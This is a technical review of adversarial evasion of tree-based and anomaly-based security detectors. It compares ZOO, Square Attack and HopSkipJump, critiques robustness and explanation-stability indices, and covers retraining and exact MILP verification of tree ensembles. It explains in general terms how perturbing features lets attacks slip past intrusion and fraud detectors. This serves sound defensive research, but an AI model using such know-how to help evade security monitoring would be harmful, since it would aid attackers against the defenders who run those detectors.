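A larger change can reduce what the attacker gains. In the toy example, the fraudster had to give up 700 of 1,000 euros to avoid the alert. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured a similar trade-off for records planted in training data. The most damaging planted records received the highest anomaly scores from an isolation forest on all three of their real datasets. When the researchers kept the planted records close to existing data, most no longer stood out, but they also did less harm. On synthetic data, one unrestricted record lowered a classifier's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With a simple distance-based filter, the worst record that got through lowered it only to about 94%.

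That argument only applies to attacks the detector would have caught. An isolation forest tends to catch the most conspicuous anomalies, which need the largest changes to hide. If a study measures the change only for detected anomalies, a detector can appear harder to evade because it misses the subtle ones. Wang does not state in the slides whether the 1,000 records included anomalies the isolation forest had missed, and the forest's lower F1 suggests it made more errors than the supervised models.

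A fairer comparison counts every missed attack as needing a change of zero. The median change needed to evade Zaro's isolation forest is then zero, because the forest misses about nine in ten attacks when they are unmodified. Port scans account for almost all of the change needed, and an attacker guessing passwords doesn't have to change anything.

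## Attacks on random forests and boosted trees that also change the explanation

Most tests of evasion measure only changes in the alert, and most tests of explanations use random noise. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how the same attacks affect both alerts and explanations. Their detectors are supervised, so an attack succeeds when the detector gives a record the wrong label. The choice of attack mattered at least as much as the choice of detector, and XGBoost's explanations changed even under an attack that hardly ever changed its output.

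### Four datasets and one budget

| Dataset | Content | Records | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Web pages, half of them phishing | 10,000 | 48 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Network connections | 82,332 | 43 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Traffic of Internet of Things devices | 40,000 | 10 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Encrypted web traffic | 20,000 | 83 |

Rajhans and Khawarey trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on each dataset. For the first two datasets in the table, each model had 200 trees, up to 12 levels deep in the forest and six in XGBoost. For NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021, each model had 100 trees, up to eight levels deep in the forest and five in XGBoost. Without an attack, every model labelled at least 96% of the test records correctly.

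The researchers rescaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1 and let the attacks change it by at most ε, for ten values of ε from 0 to 0.3. If the length of a web address has a standard deviation of 20 characters, an attack at ε = 0.3 can add or remove up to six characters. They ran ZOO and Square Attack on 300 test records, and the slower HopSkipJump on 120. They measured attributions with interventional TreeSHAP on a separate sample of 256 records.

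The robustness index (RI) is the detector's average accuracy over all budgets up to the largest:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

Here Acc(ε) is the share of records that the detector still labels correctly when the attack can move each feature by up to ε, and ε_max is 0.3. For example, if accuracy falls steadily from 0.98 at ε = 0 to zero at ε = 0.22 and stays there, the index is 0.36.

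The index counts both missed attacks and false alarms on harmless records, but an evader gains nothing from false alarms. If every attack evaded the detector and harmless records stayed as they were, accuracy on a balanced sample would still be about 0.5. An index well below 0.5 therefore includes many false alarms, so a separate figure for attack records would be more useful.

### Three attacks that need no gradient

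Attacks that follow the gradient don't work on tree ensembles, so Rajhans and Khawarey used three black-box attacks, which search in different ways.

The ZOO attack estimates the gradient from queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) designed the original version, described in *ZOO*, for neural networks. It queries the model with one feature raised by a tiny amount h, queries it again with that feature lowered by h, and divides the difference between the two outputs by 2h. It then moves the feature in whichever direction helps the attacker. They set h to 0.0001, which is enough for a neural network because its output responds to almost any change.

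If the nearest threshold in a tree is 0.25 above the record's value, both queries end in the same leaf and return the same output. The estimated slope is then zero, even though a move of 0.3 would cross the threshold and might change the label. Rajhans and Khawarey compared the original record with one small step instead of using two steps, and this fails for the same reason. The mathematical guarantees for this kind of search assume a smooth function, and a tree is not smooth.

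*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses a random search instead of estimating slopes. It moves a group of features to the edge of the budget, x − ε or x + ε, and keeps the move if the score gets closer to a wrong label. Otherwise it discards the move and tries another group. The groups start large and shrink over time. In an image, each group is a square of neighbouring pixels. The columns of a table have no natural neighbours, so the groups there are largely arbitrary.

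Square Attack can cross any threshold within the budget because every trial moves the features it changes to the edge of that budget. It can miss an evasion that requires a value between the two edges, for example when the detector treats a feature as normal only within a narrow range.

HopSkipJump needs only the label, not the score. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, describe a loop:

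1. Start from a point that has the desired label. Move it towards the original record, using a binary search, until it lies just on the desired side of the boundary.
2. Take small random steps from there and record which ones keep the desired label. These steps show roughly which direction leads away from the boundary.
3. Take a larger step in that direction, return to the boundary by binary search, and repeat.

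This attack can work even though each leaf gives a constant output, because at the boundary even a tiny step can change the label. It is weaker with many features, because random steps then estimate the direction poorly. Rajhans and Khawarey allowed 20 random steps per round. Where the boundary is flat, a direction estimated from 20 steps is off by about 40 degrees with ten features and about 62 degrees with 48.

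### A weak attack makes a detector look strong

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | RI, ZOO | RI, HopSkipJump | RI, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
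| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

A tester who attacked XGBoost on the phishing data with ZOO alone would report an index of 0.98, almost the same as the detector's accuracy without any attack. HopSkipJump lowers the same detector's index to 0.65, and Square Attack lowers it to 0.36. ZOO would also make XGBoost look more robust than the random forest on all four datasets, but the forest does better on three of them under Square Attack.

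The gap between ZOO and Square Attack is not due to chance. Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and XGBoost's average gap was between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

ZOO failed because its step size was too small, not because it made too few queries. On the phishing data it used 980 queries per record at each budget, while Square Attack used 150. In an extra test on 50 phishing records, increasing ZOO's number of steps from 20 to 200 left XGBoost's index at 0.920 and lowered the forest's slightly, from 0.843 to 0.820. These tests did not vary the step size. With steps as large as the budget, ZOO would resemble the coordinate search that Zaro used successfully against an isolation forest.

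Rajhans and Khawarey argue that the forest is more vulnerable to ZOO because averaging makes its output smoother. The output is still flat between thresholds, but the forest probably has many more thresholds. A tree with 12 levels of tests can contain 4,095 and one with six levels only 63, so a small step is more likely to cross a threshold in the forest. Rajhans and Khawarey also suggest that ZOO works better with fewer features, because the forest's index was only 0.679 on the dataset with ten features, but the index was even lower, 0.654, on HIKARI-2021, which has 83.

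HopSkipJump can be as misleading as ZOO. For the random forest on UNSW-NB15, the index was 0.844 under HopSkipJump and 0.184 under Square Attack. That gap is larger than any ZOO produced for an XGBoost model.

Earlier results therefore depend on which attacks the researchers chose. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forests* (2019) tested its defence with ZOO, which it describes as "one of the strongest black-box attack methods". It also used an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels and one that trains a substitute model.

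The same problem can arise with neural networks, for a different reason. *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) compared two gradient attacks on a small network. FGSM moves every feature by the full budget in one step, while PGD takes ten smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. The network's index on UNSW-NB15 was higher under PGD (0.733) than under FGSM (0.692), even though PGD is supposed to be the stronger attack.

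In the follow-up paper, Rajhans and Khawarey varied PGD's step size and found that it was the cause. The index fell from 0.776 with steps of 0.005 to 0.674 with steps of 0.1, compared with 0.713 for FGSM in the same test. They attribute this to PGD pulling each step back into the allowed range. A simpler explanation is that the original setting, ten steps of 0.01, could move a feature by at most 0.1, which is no more than a third of the largest budget.

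Tree models can face worse attacks than Square Attack. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, measure how far a record has to move in a given direction before its label changes. This distance usually varies gradually with the direction, even for trees, so an attack can search for the direction with the shortest distance. Their attack evaded boosted trees within a limit of 30,000 queries, 200 times the limit Rajhans and Khawarey gave Square Attack.

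*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) presents an attack that requires knowing the trees. It describes a record by the combination of leaves the record reaches, one per tree, and repeatedly moves to a combination that differs in a single leaf. It finds smaller evasions than attacks that use only labels, so the random forest's 0.793 on the phishing data may be far too optimistic.

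### How early the explanation changes

Rajhans and Khawarey summarise the effect on explanations in the Explainability Stability Index (ESI). Let D(ε) be the average absolute change in an attribution, over all features and test records, when the attack has a budget of ε. Then

ESI = 1 − (1/ε_max) ∫ D(ε)/D(ε_max) dε, from 0 to ε_max

They present it on the same 0 to 1 scale as the robustness index, with higher values for more stable explanations. A few invented cases show what it actually measures. The last column uses their ten budgets and their straight-line interpolation between the measured points.

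| How the attribution change grows | Exact ESI | ESI with ten budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Complete at the smallest budget above zero | about 0 | 0.056 |
| In proportion to the budget | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None until the largest budget | about 1 | 0.944 |

If every attribution change doubles, D(ε) and D(ε_max) both double, so the ESI stays the same. Suppose one detector's attributions change by 0.001 at every budget above zero, while another's change in proportion to the budget, reaching 0.5 at ε_max. The first detector gets an ESI of 0.056 and the second gets 0.5, although the second detector's explanations change up to 500 times as much.

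The index thus measures how soon explanations change, not how much. Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that the index is relative and recommend using it to study one model across budgets. But they also use it to compare models, and treat low values as evidence of large changes.

| Dataset | Random forest, ZOO | XGBoost, ZOO | Random forest, Square Attack | XGBoost, Square Attack | Seeds with a higher ESI for the forest, ZOO |
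|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.287 | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.117 | 4 of 5 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.184 | 0.155 | 5 of 5 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.214 | 0.159 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 | 3 of 5 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.176 | 4 of 5 |

Under ZOO, the index was between 0.056 and 0.159 for XGBoost and between 0.140 and 0.287 for the random forest. These values are far below 0.5, so much of the change in attributions occurred at small budgets. XGBoost's 0.056 on HIKARI-2021 is the lowest possible value with ten budgets if the change in attributions never shrinks as the budget grows. Changing the input by one thirtieth of a standard deviation altered XGBoost's attributions on that dataset about as much as a change nine times as large.

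This could be a side effect of ZOO's failure. If ZOO moves only features that are very close to a threshold, it crosses that threshold at the smallest budget and gains little from a larger one. Rajhans and Khawarey checked this by recalculating the index under Square Attack. The forest still had the higher value on the phishing data and UNSW-NB15, but the two models tied on NF-ToN-IoT and the order reversed on HIKARI-2021.

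The forest's lead also remains somewhat uncertain after repetitions with different seeds. On NF-ToN-IoT, its average lead under ZOO was 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.082, which Rajhans and Khawarey call inconclusive. The result is clearest on UNSW-NB15, where the lead was 0.067 with a standard deviation of 0.015.

### What the size of the change means

The raw changes are not directly comparable either, because XGBoost's are in log-odds and the random forest's are in probability, as in Tolay's study. Under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, the average change per feature was 0.063 to 0.101 for XGBoost and 0.008 to 0.010 for the forest. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that XGBoost's explanations changed far more and that the index hid this.

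The tenfold difference, however, may come mostly from the units, since XGBoost's changes are measured in log-odds and the forest's in probability. Summed over all 83 features, the changes are at most about 8.4 in log-odds for XGBoost and 0.83 in probability for the forest. Moving XGBoost's output from a probability of 0.985 to 0.015 takes a change of 8.4 in log-odds, and moving the forest's from 0.915 to 0.085 takes 0.83 in probability. Both totals are therefore about as large as the attack would need to turn a confident alert into a confident all-clear.

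Square Attack also changed many labels, so some of the changes in the attributions correctly explain new outputs. To find explanations that mislead an analyst about a real alert, a tester should analyse only the attack records that the detector still flags.

ZOO came close to such a test on the phishing data, because it changed XGBoost's attributions but almost none of its labels. This supports Rajhans and Khawarey's main point, that an attack can change a detector's explanations without changing its labels. But we cannot tell from an ESI of 0.111 whether the changes were large enough to replace the top features on an analyst's list.

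### Other measurements of attribution change

Tolay's test, which used random noise instead of an attack, also found XGBoost less stable than the random forest. Its results at half the noise are consistent with the idea that XGBoost's explanations change early. At that level, XGBoost's average relative change was 0.168, or 89% of its change at full noise, while the forest's was 0.064, or 66%. A change proportional to the noise would have given 50%.

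Rajhans and Khawarey suspect that boosting itself makes attributions less stable, because it adds up many small corrections while a forest averages complete predictions. They did not test this by varying the number or depth of the trees, and their two kinds of model also differed in tree depth.

Other studies offer weaker evidence. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) attacked a neural network for credit scoring and reports that its SHAP attributions often changed before its AUROC fell. Such changes would be a useful early warning, but Baviskar gives no figures for them, and the AUROC had already fallen from 0.735 to about 0.712 at the smallest attack budget tested.

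Rajhans and Khawarey report that, in their own neural network, the features with the steepest gradients also had the largest attribution changes. The examples in their earlier paper show little overlap. Insecure forms and the number of dashes in the address had steep gradients, while features describing external links and resources had the largest attribution changes.

The explanation of a successful evasion may not show what the attacker changed. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) examined evasions of image and malware classifiers, including several tree-based ones. They compared the features each attack changed with the features that favoured the wrong label according to the explanation. On average, 45% of a model's evasive inputs showed only a weak match, and 36% of the changes to individual features worked against the evasion.

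### Changes that no attacker can make

Rajhans and Khawarey's attacks all change each feature independently, which can produce impossible records. For instance, the number of bytes in a connection limits the number of packets, but an attack can raise the packet count while lowering the byte count. Impossible records make a detector look weaker than it would be against a real attacker, while a poor search for attacks makes it look stronger. These errors may not cancel out, and results can even reverse when the attacker has to produce feasible traffic.

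A yes-or-no feature coded as 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a budget of 0.3 standard deviations changes it by at most 0.15. This can produce impossible values, such as 0.85 for "contains an insecure form". The change has no effect if the detector's threshold is halfway between 0 and 1, but if the software puts the threshold exactly at 1, even a reduction to 0.99 sends the record down the other branch.

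Two detectors that classify every real page the same way can therefore differ greatly in their robustness index. Many features in the phishing data have only two or three possible values, so part of the difference between XGBoost and the random forest could come from where the software places thresholds. Restricting these features to their real values would show whether it does.

*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) has the same problem, with even simpler features. It used HopSkipJump against a decision tree and three small neural networks. All 16 features were yes-or-no values, such as whether a connection uses TCP. On 100 records, accuracy fell by 0.44 to 0.45 for the tree and one of the networks, and by 0.88 for the other two networks.

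This seems to make the tree one of the more robust models, but the study gives no limit on the size of the changes. HopSkipJump starts from a point that already has the wrong label and then shrinks the change. Without a limit, the attack fails only when it cannot find a starting point. The tree may therefore have done better because random starting points seldom had the wrong label, not because evading it took larger changes. Hakim and colleagues ran this test once and did not measure attributions under attack.

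### Retraining on attacked records

A common defence is to add attacked records with their correct labels to the training data and retrain the detector. Rajhans and Khawarey used Square Attack with the full budget of 0.3 to create altered copies equal to 25% of the training set, then attacked the retrained models.

| Dataset | Model | RI under Square Attack, before | RI under Square Attack, after | Change |
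|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.372 | 0.755 | +0.383 |
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.769 | 0.720 | −0.049 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.184 | 0.340 | +0.156 |

XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 also gained, by 0.075. The values before retraining differ slightly from the earlier results for the phishing data.

XGBoost gained most on the phishing data, and its accuracy without an attack fell by only 0.001. It cannot have simply learned to flag everything, because its accuracy stayed high on unaltered records, half of which were harmless. In Vitorino and colleagues' study, it was unclear whether a retrained isolation forest had done so. But a gain with so little loss of accuracy would also be expected if retraining mainly moved thresholds away from the exact values of yes-or-no features, in which case the detector would gain less against real attackers.

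The random forest on the phishing data was already fairly robust, and retraining made it slightly worse under all three attacks. Rajhans and Khawarey think the copies altered with the full budget were too extreme for the forest, and they recommend testing several budgets and choosing a smaller one. The forest's loss of 0.049 is small compared with XGBoost's gain and could be partly due to chance.

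The forest on UNSW-NB15 improved but remained easy to evade. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to 0.32 at a budget of 0.167, but was only 0.07 at a budget of 0.3. Its index under HopSkipJump did not change.

ZOO was misleading here too. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928 after retraining. A tester who relied on ZOO would have rejected a defence that doubled the index under the stronger attack. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute the fall to a smoother output, which ZOO can exploit more easily. They did not measure how retraining affected the explanations, so it's unknown whether the more robust XGBoost model also had more stable attributions.

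Retraining a tree ensemble to resist one kind of attack can also make it more vulnerable to another. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that retrained tree ensembles on attacks that changed as few features as possible. The retrained models resisted such attacks better but became noticeably less robust to small changes in many features.

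They propose changing how the trees choose their splits instead. For each possible threshold, their algorithm finds the training records within ε of it, which an attacker could push to either side, and estimates the worst result the attacker could cause. It then picks the split whose worst result is best. In their example with ten points, the usual method picks a split that classifies eight correctly, but an attacker who can move every point slightly can make all ten wrong. Another split classifies only seven correctly, but it still classifies seven correctly however the attacker moves the points within ε.

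## Exact search for evasions when the attacker is constrained

When Square Attack or any other search fails to evade a detector, a better search might still succeed, so the robustness Rajhans and Khawarey measured is only an upper limit. Trees allow a stronger test because they divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. A program can in principle check every region within the attacker's reach and prove that the detector still raises the alert in all of them. Zaro ran this check on a random forest and an XGBoost model and found that an attacker with a realistic budget could hardly ever evade them, although other studies had found the same kinds of model fragile.

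### Checking one tree

Suppose a detector consists of a single tree with two features: how long a network session lasts and how much data it sends. The tree flags a session of up to 10 minutes if it sends more than 5 megabytes, and a longer session if it sends more than 8. Each of the tree's four leaves corresponds to a rectangular box of inputs. The last column shows how far a session of 9.2 minutes and 8.6 megabytes would have to move to enter each box, measured by the larger of the two changes.

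| Leaf | Duration | Data sent | Output | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 10 | Up to 5 | Normal | 3.6 |
| B | Up to 10 | Over 5 | Alert | 0 |
| C | Over 10 | Up to 8 | Normal | 0.8 |
| D | Over 10 | Over 8 | Alert | 0.8 |

The session starts in leaf B. The nearest leaf without an alert is C, which the session would reach with 0.8 more minutes and 0.6 fewer megabytes. With a perturbation budget of ε = 0.7, the attacker can't reach A or C, so no evasion exists, but one does with ε = 1. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this check takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the tree, so even a large tree is easy to verify.

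A heuristic attack can miss the evasion through leaf C. A longer session that still sends 8.6 megabytes lands in leaf D, and a session of 9.2 minutes that sends 7.6 megabytes stays in leaf B. Both trigger an alert, so a search that changes one feature at a time and keeps only changes that help stops at the original session. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of search on boosted trees that recognise handwritten digits. It found evasions at an average Euclidean distance of 0.229 from the original input, while their own attack, which moves from leaf to leaf, found them at 0.108.

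### Checking an ensemble

To evade an ensemble, the attacker needs one leaf from each tree, and the boxes of those leaves must all have a point in common. A hundred trees with 64 leaves each have about 10¹⁸⁰ combinations of leaves. In most combinations the boxes have no common point, but there are too many for a program to check each one.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program. In such a program, a solver minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, and some of the variables have to be whole numbers. For the session above, the program looks like this:

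- Each distinct test gets a variable that is 1 if the changed session passes the test and 0 if it doesn't. Here p₁ stands for "duration at most 10", p₂ for "data at most 5" and p₃ for "data at most 8".
- Each leaf gets a variable, l_A to l_D, which is 1 if the changed session ends there and 0 otherwise.
- The tests must not contradict each other. A session that sends at most 5 megabytes also sends at most 8, so p₂ ≤ p₃.
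- The leaves must agree with the tests. Exactly one leaf is active, so l_A + l_B + l_C + l_D = 1. The root requires l_A + l_B = p₁, and the two lower tests require l_A ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l_B and l_C ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − l_D.
- The alert must disappear. If alert leaves have the value 1 and normal leaves −1, then −l_A + l_B − l_C + l_D must be at most 0.
- The solver minimises b, the largest change to any feature. Leaving the first ten minutes costs 0.8, so b ≥ 0.8(1 − p₁). Sending at most 8 megabytes costs 0.6 and sending at most 5 costs another 3, so b ≥ 0.6p₃ + 3p₂.

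The solution is p₁ = 0, p₂ = 0 and p₃ = 1, which activates leaf C and gives b = 0.8.

Each additional tree adds leaf variables to the program, and the output constraint sums the values of all active leaves. Trees that use the same feature are linked because their tests on it must be consistent. A tester can also fix ε and ask whether any solution exists, instead of looking for the smallest change. If the solver proves that none exists, this certifies that the alert on this record survives every allowed change.

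A tester can also add the attacker's limits to the program as constraints. The tester fixes features outside the attacker's control at their original values. If exactly one of several yes-or-no features must be on, the tester adds one equation that rules out all other combinations.

The same program should work for an isolation forest, with path lengths as the leaf values. For a forest of 100 trees that raises an alert at scores above 0.6, the output constraint would require the path lengths to add up to at least 755. Koball and colleagues used a heuristic search instead, so the large changes they found may not be the smallest possible.

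### Why the problem is hard

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding an input for which a tree ensemble produces a given output is NP-complete, even with no limit on how far that input is from the original. No known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and such an algorithm exists only if P = NP.

The proof translates 3-SAT into trees. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three variables each, such as "a or not b or c". Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables. The one path that makes the clause false ends in a leaf that returns minus the total number of clauses, and all other leaves return 1. With 13 clauses, values that satisfy every clause give a total of 13, while values that violate even one give at most 12 − 13 = −1. A fast method for finding an input with a positive total would therefore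 also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Exact search can be hard in the worst case, but a solver can often handle real ensembles. Kantchelian and colleagues trained several models to tell handwritten twos from sixes in images of 784 pixels. The boosted trees and the random forest misclassified at most 0.25% of the test images, but smaller changes were enough to fool them than any other kind of model, including a neural network, under all four measures of distance. The solver could handle 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4. After the researchers retrained the boosted trees on evasions and increased the depth to 6, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine.

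### Faster bounds and attacks

Checking whether an alert survives a given ε doesn't require the exact evasion distance. Chen and colleagues discard all leaves that the attacker cannot reach within ε, take the remaining leaf most favourable to the attacker in each tree, and add up their values. If the total still triggers the alert, no evasion exists within ε.

The sum of the trees' lowest outputs can be too pessimistic, because the leaves that produce them may contradict each other. Suppose a session of 9.2 minutes may change by up to one minute, and three trees raise an alert if their outputs add up to more than 0. The first returns −1 for sessions over 10 minutes and 2 otherwise, the second returns −2 for sessions under 9 minutes and 1 otherwise, and the third always returns 1. The lowest outputs add up to −2, so an evasion seems possible. But no session is both over 10 and under 9 minutes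 long. If the tester merges the first two trees and keeps only combinations that can occur, the lowest total is 1, so no allowed change can evade the alert.

Merging all the trees would give the exact answer but could take a very long time, so the method merges small groups of trees and can stop at any stage with a valid bound. On nine datasets with ordinary boosted trees, the average distance it guaranteed was 66% to 100% of the exact distance. On HIGGS, a large physics dataset, it took 1.3 seconds per record, compared with 68 minutes for the exact program.

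The exact distances were small, averaging between 0.00076 and 0.21 for features scaled from 0 to 1. Attacks that use only a model's labels can greatly overestimate these distances. On the webspam dataset, the attack by Cheng and colleagues found evasions at an average distance of 0.027, about 35 times the true minimum.

Attacks that use the structure of the trees come much closer to the smallest evasion distance. On boosted trees, the leaf-to-leaf attack of Zhang and colleagues found evasions at 1.00 to 2.15 times the exact smallest distance, and it took 0.036 seconds per record on HIGGS. A tester can run this attack together with a method that guarantees a distance within which no evasion exists. The true smallest distance must lie between the guaranteed distance and the distance the attack finds.

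Restricting the search to a few features also saves time. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues noticed that evasions of the same ensemble tend to change the same features. On ten datasets, their method selected 17% of the features on average, and changing only those was enough to evade the ensemble for about 90% of the records where evasion was possible. If the restricted search fails, the method can search all the features, so it still finds any evasion that the full search would find.

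Developers can also train an ensemble so that it is easy to verify. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) requires any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than 2ε apart. A change of up to ε in that feature can then cross thresholds in only one tree, so the attacker can reach the most favourable leaf in every tree at once, and the total of those leaves is exact. Verification takes time proportional to the number of nodes. This works only if ε limits each feature separately. If the limit applies to the total change across features, the attacker must choose which trees to target, which makes the problem NP-hard again.

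### Two detectors that resisted an exact search

Zaro applied the exact program to detectors of network attacks. It used the same corrected CIC-IDS2017 traffic as the isolation forest test, but first removed about 385,000 records, nearly all exact duplicates, which left 1.7 million. Unlike the isolation forest, these detectors were trained on labelled attacks. The random forest had 100 trees, and the XGBoost model had 300 trees of depth 8. Each of five repetitions used a different random seed, which changed the split, the sampled records and the models. The alert threshold again allowed 1% false positives.

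The attacker controls what its own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers or how the network protocol frames the exchange. It can therefore change 42 of the 82 features, such as packet sizes and the time between packets. At ε = 0.2, the attacker can multiply or divide a typical feature by about 1.9. After each change, the search repairs the record by moving values back into the range of the training data, rounding counts to whole numbers, and putting each minimum, mean and maximum in the right order.

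The coordinate search that Zaro also used on the isolation forest tries only the two ends of the allowed range, so it can miss a narrow interval in between where the alert disappears. Zaro therefore added a search that uses the trees' split thresholds. For each feature, it tries a value just below and just above each of up to 24 thresholds within the allowed range and keeps the value with the lowest score. It goes through all the features three times. Because it still changes one feature at a time, it could miss an evasion like the one through leaf C, which the exact program can find.

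| Share of attack records detected | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Search around thresholds, ε = 0.2 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Exact search, ε = 0.2 | 99.8% to 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Search around thresholds, ε = 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Exact search, ε = 0.5 | 98.8% to 99.3% | 99.3% to 99.7% |

The exact search covered up to 200 records per attack type and seed. The solver found 55 evasions in roughly 20,000 searches. It left 49 cases undecided because it either ran out of time or returned a solution that did not evade the real model, so the results are ranges.

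Two results in the table conflict. At ε = 0.2, the threshold search lowers XGBoost's detection rate to 99.7%, so it found some evasions, but the exact search proved that none exist. Zaro does not explain the difference, but perhaps the two searches covered slightly different changes. For example, if the budget lets a packet count rise from 3 to 3.6, rounding gives 4, which is outside the range that the exact search covers. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

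Two neural networks in the same study did worse. They detected at least 90.9% and 94.6% of the attacks at ε = 0.2, but only 18.7% and 66.7% at ε = 0.5. With handwritten digits, by contrast, the trees were easier to evade than the neural network.

### Why the same kinds of model looked fragile elsewhere

XGBoost's robustness index under Square Attack was between 0.30 and 0.46 on Rajhans and Khawarey's four datasets. A weak attack can't explain the difference from Zaro's result, since Zaro's search was exact, but several other differences between the studies could.

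The most obvious is the restriction to 42 of the 82 features. Rajhans and Khawarey let the attacker change every feature, and Kantchelian and colleagues let it change every pixel. Zaro suspects that many splits in the trees use the server's responses and protocol flags, which the attacker can't change. If 60 of 100 trees in a forest flag a record using only those features, no change to the others can bring the share of votes for an alert below 60%. The results of Cascioli and colleagues make this plausible, because evasions that depend on a few features become impossible if the attacker can't change those features. Zaro did not test this, but repeating the exact search with all 82 features open to change would test it directly.

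The scale of the features matters too. Zaro measured changes on a logarithmic scale, where a limit restricts the factor by which a feature can change. On an ordinary scale, if the number of bytes per connection has a standard deviation of one million, an attacker limited to 0.3 standard deviations could add 300,000 bytes to a connection of 500, a 600-fold increase.

The alert threshold may also have made evasion harder. If 99% of harmless records score below 0.1, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% raises an alert at 0.1. The attacker then has to make about 90% of the trees in a random forest vote "harmless", instead of the half needed under an ordinary majority vote. Zaro did not vary the scale or the threshold, so their effects are unknown.

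Zaro tested whether the data made the task too easy. With a random split, nearly identical records from the same attack session can end up in both the training and the test data. When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and tested on the rest, detection under attack at ε = 0.2 fell only from 99.8% to 98.5% for the random forest and to 98.2% for XGBoost. On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the figures were 99.8% and 99.1%. These tests used the coordinate search, not the exact one. Both datasets come from the same family of benchmarks, so the results don't show how the models would do on Rajhans and Khawarey's data.

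### Records that no traffic could produce

Many features are calculated from others. For example, bytes per second is total bytes divided by duration. If an attack stretches a 1,000-byte flow from two seconds to three but leaves the rate at 500 bytes per second, no real traffic could produce the resulting record. Zaro checked eight such identities. All unmodified test records satisfied them, but averaged over the identities, 74% to 93% of the modified records, depending on the attack, broke an identity that involved a changed feature.

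Zaro then repeated most of the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. Under the coordinate search at ε = 0.5, detection went from 99.8% to 99.7% for the random forest and from 99.3% to 99.4% for XGBoost. Detection could hardly have risen for these models, because the original attacks almost never succeeded. The neural networks provide a better test of whether impossible records had made the attack look stronger than it was. Detection went from 18.7% to 20.7% for one network and from 66.7% to 65.6% for the other, and neither change was statistically significant.

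The repair may not weaken the attack, because it can change the rate by more than ε = 0.2 would typically allow. For example, if the attacker almost doubles the number of bytes and almost halves the duration, the recalculated rate rises by a factor of about 3.6.

The exact search did not enforce the eight identities, so some of the 55 evasions may be impossible in practice. Even a record that satisfies all eight may not correspond to any real sequence of packets, and Zaro names attacks built from actual traffic as the stronger test. The search's certificates for records within the budget still hold, because a proof that covers all combinations of values also covers those that satisfy the identities.

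### Robustness did not predict the detection of new attacks

Zaro had planned to use modified attacks as a substitute for new ones, and left out whole families of attacks only to check that the substitute worked, which it didn't. For each family in the table, Zaro retrained the models without that family and measured how many of its records they detected at the same 1% false-positive rate.

| Family left out of training | Test records per seed | Random forest | XGBoost |
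|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Distributed denial of service | 5,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% |
| Web attack | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% |
| **Mean** | | **76.2%** | **40.2%** |

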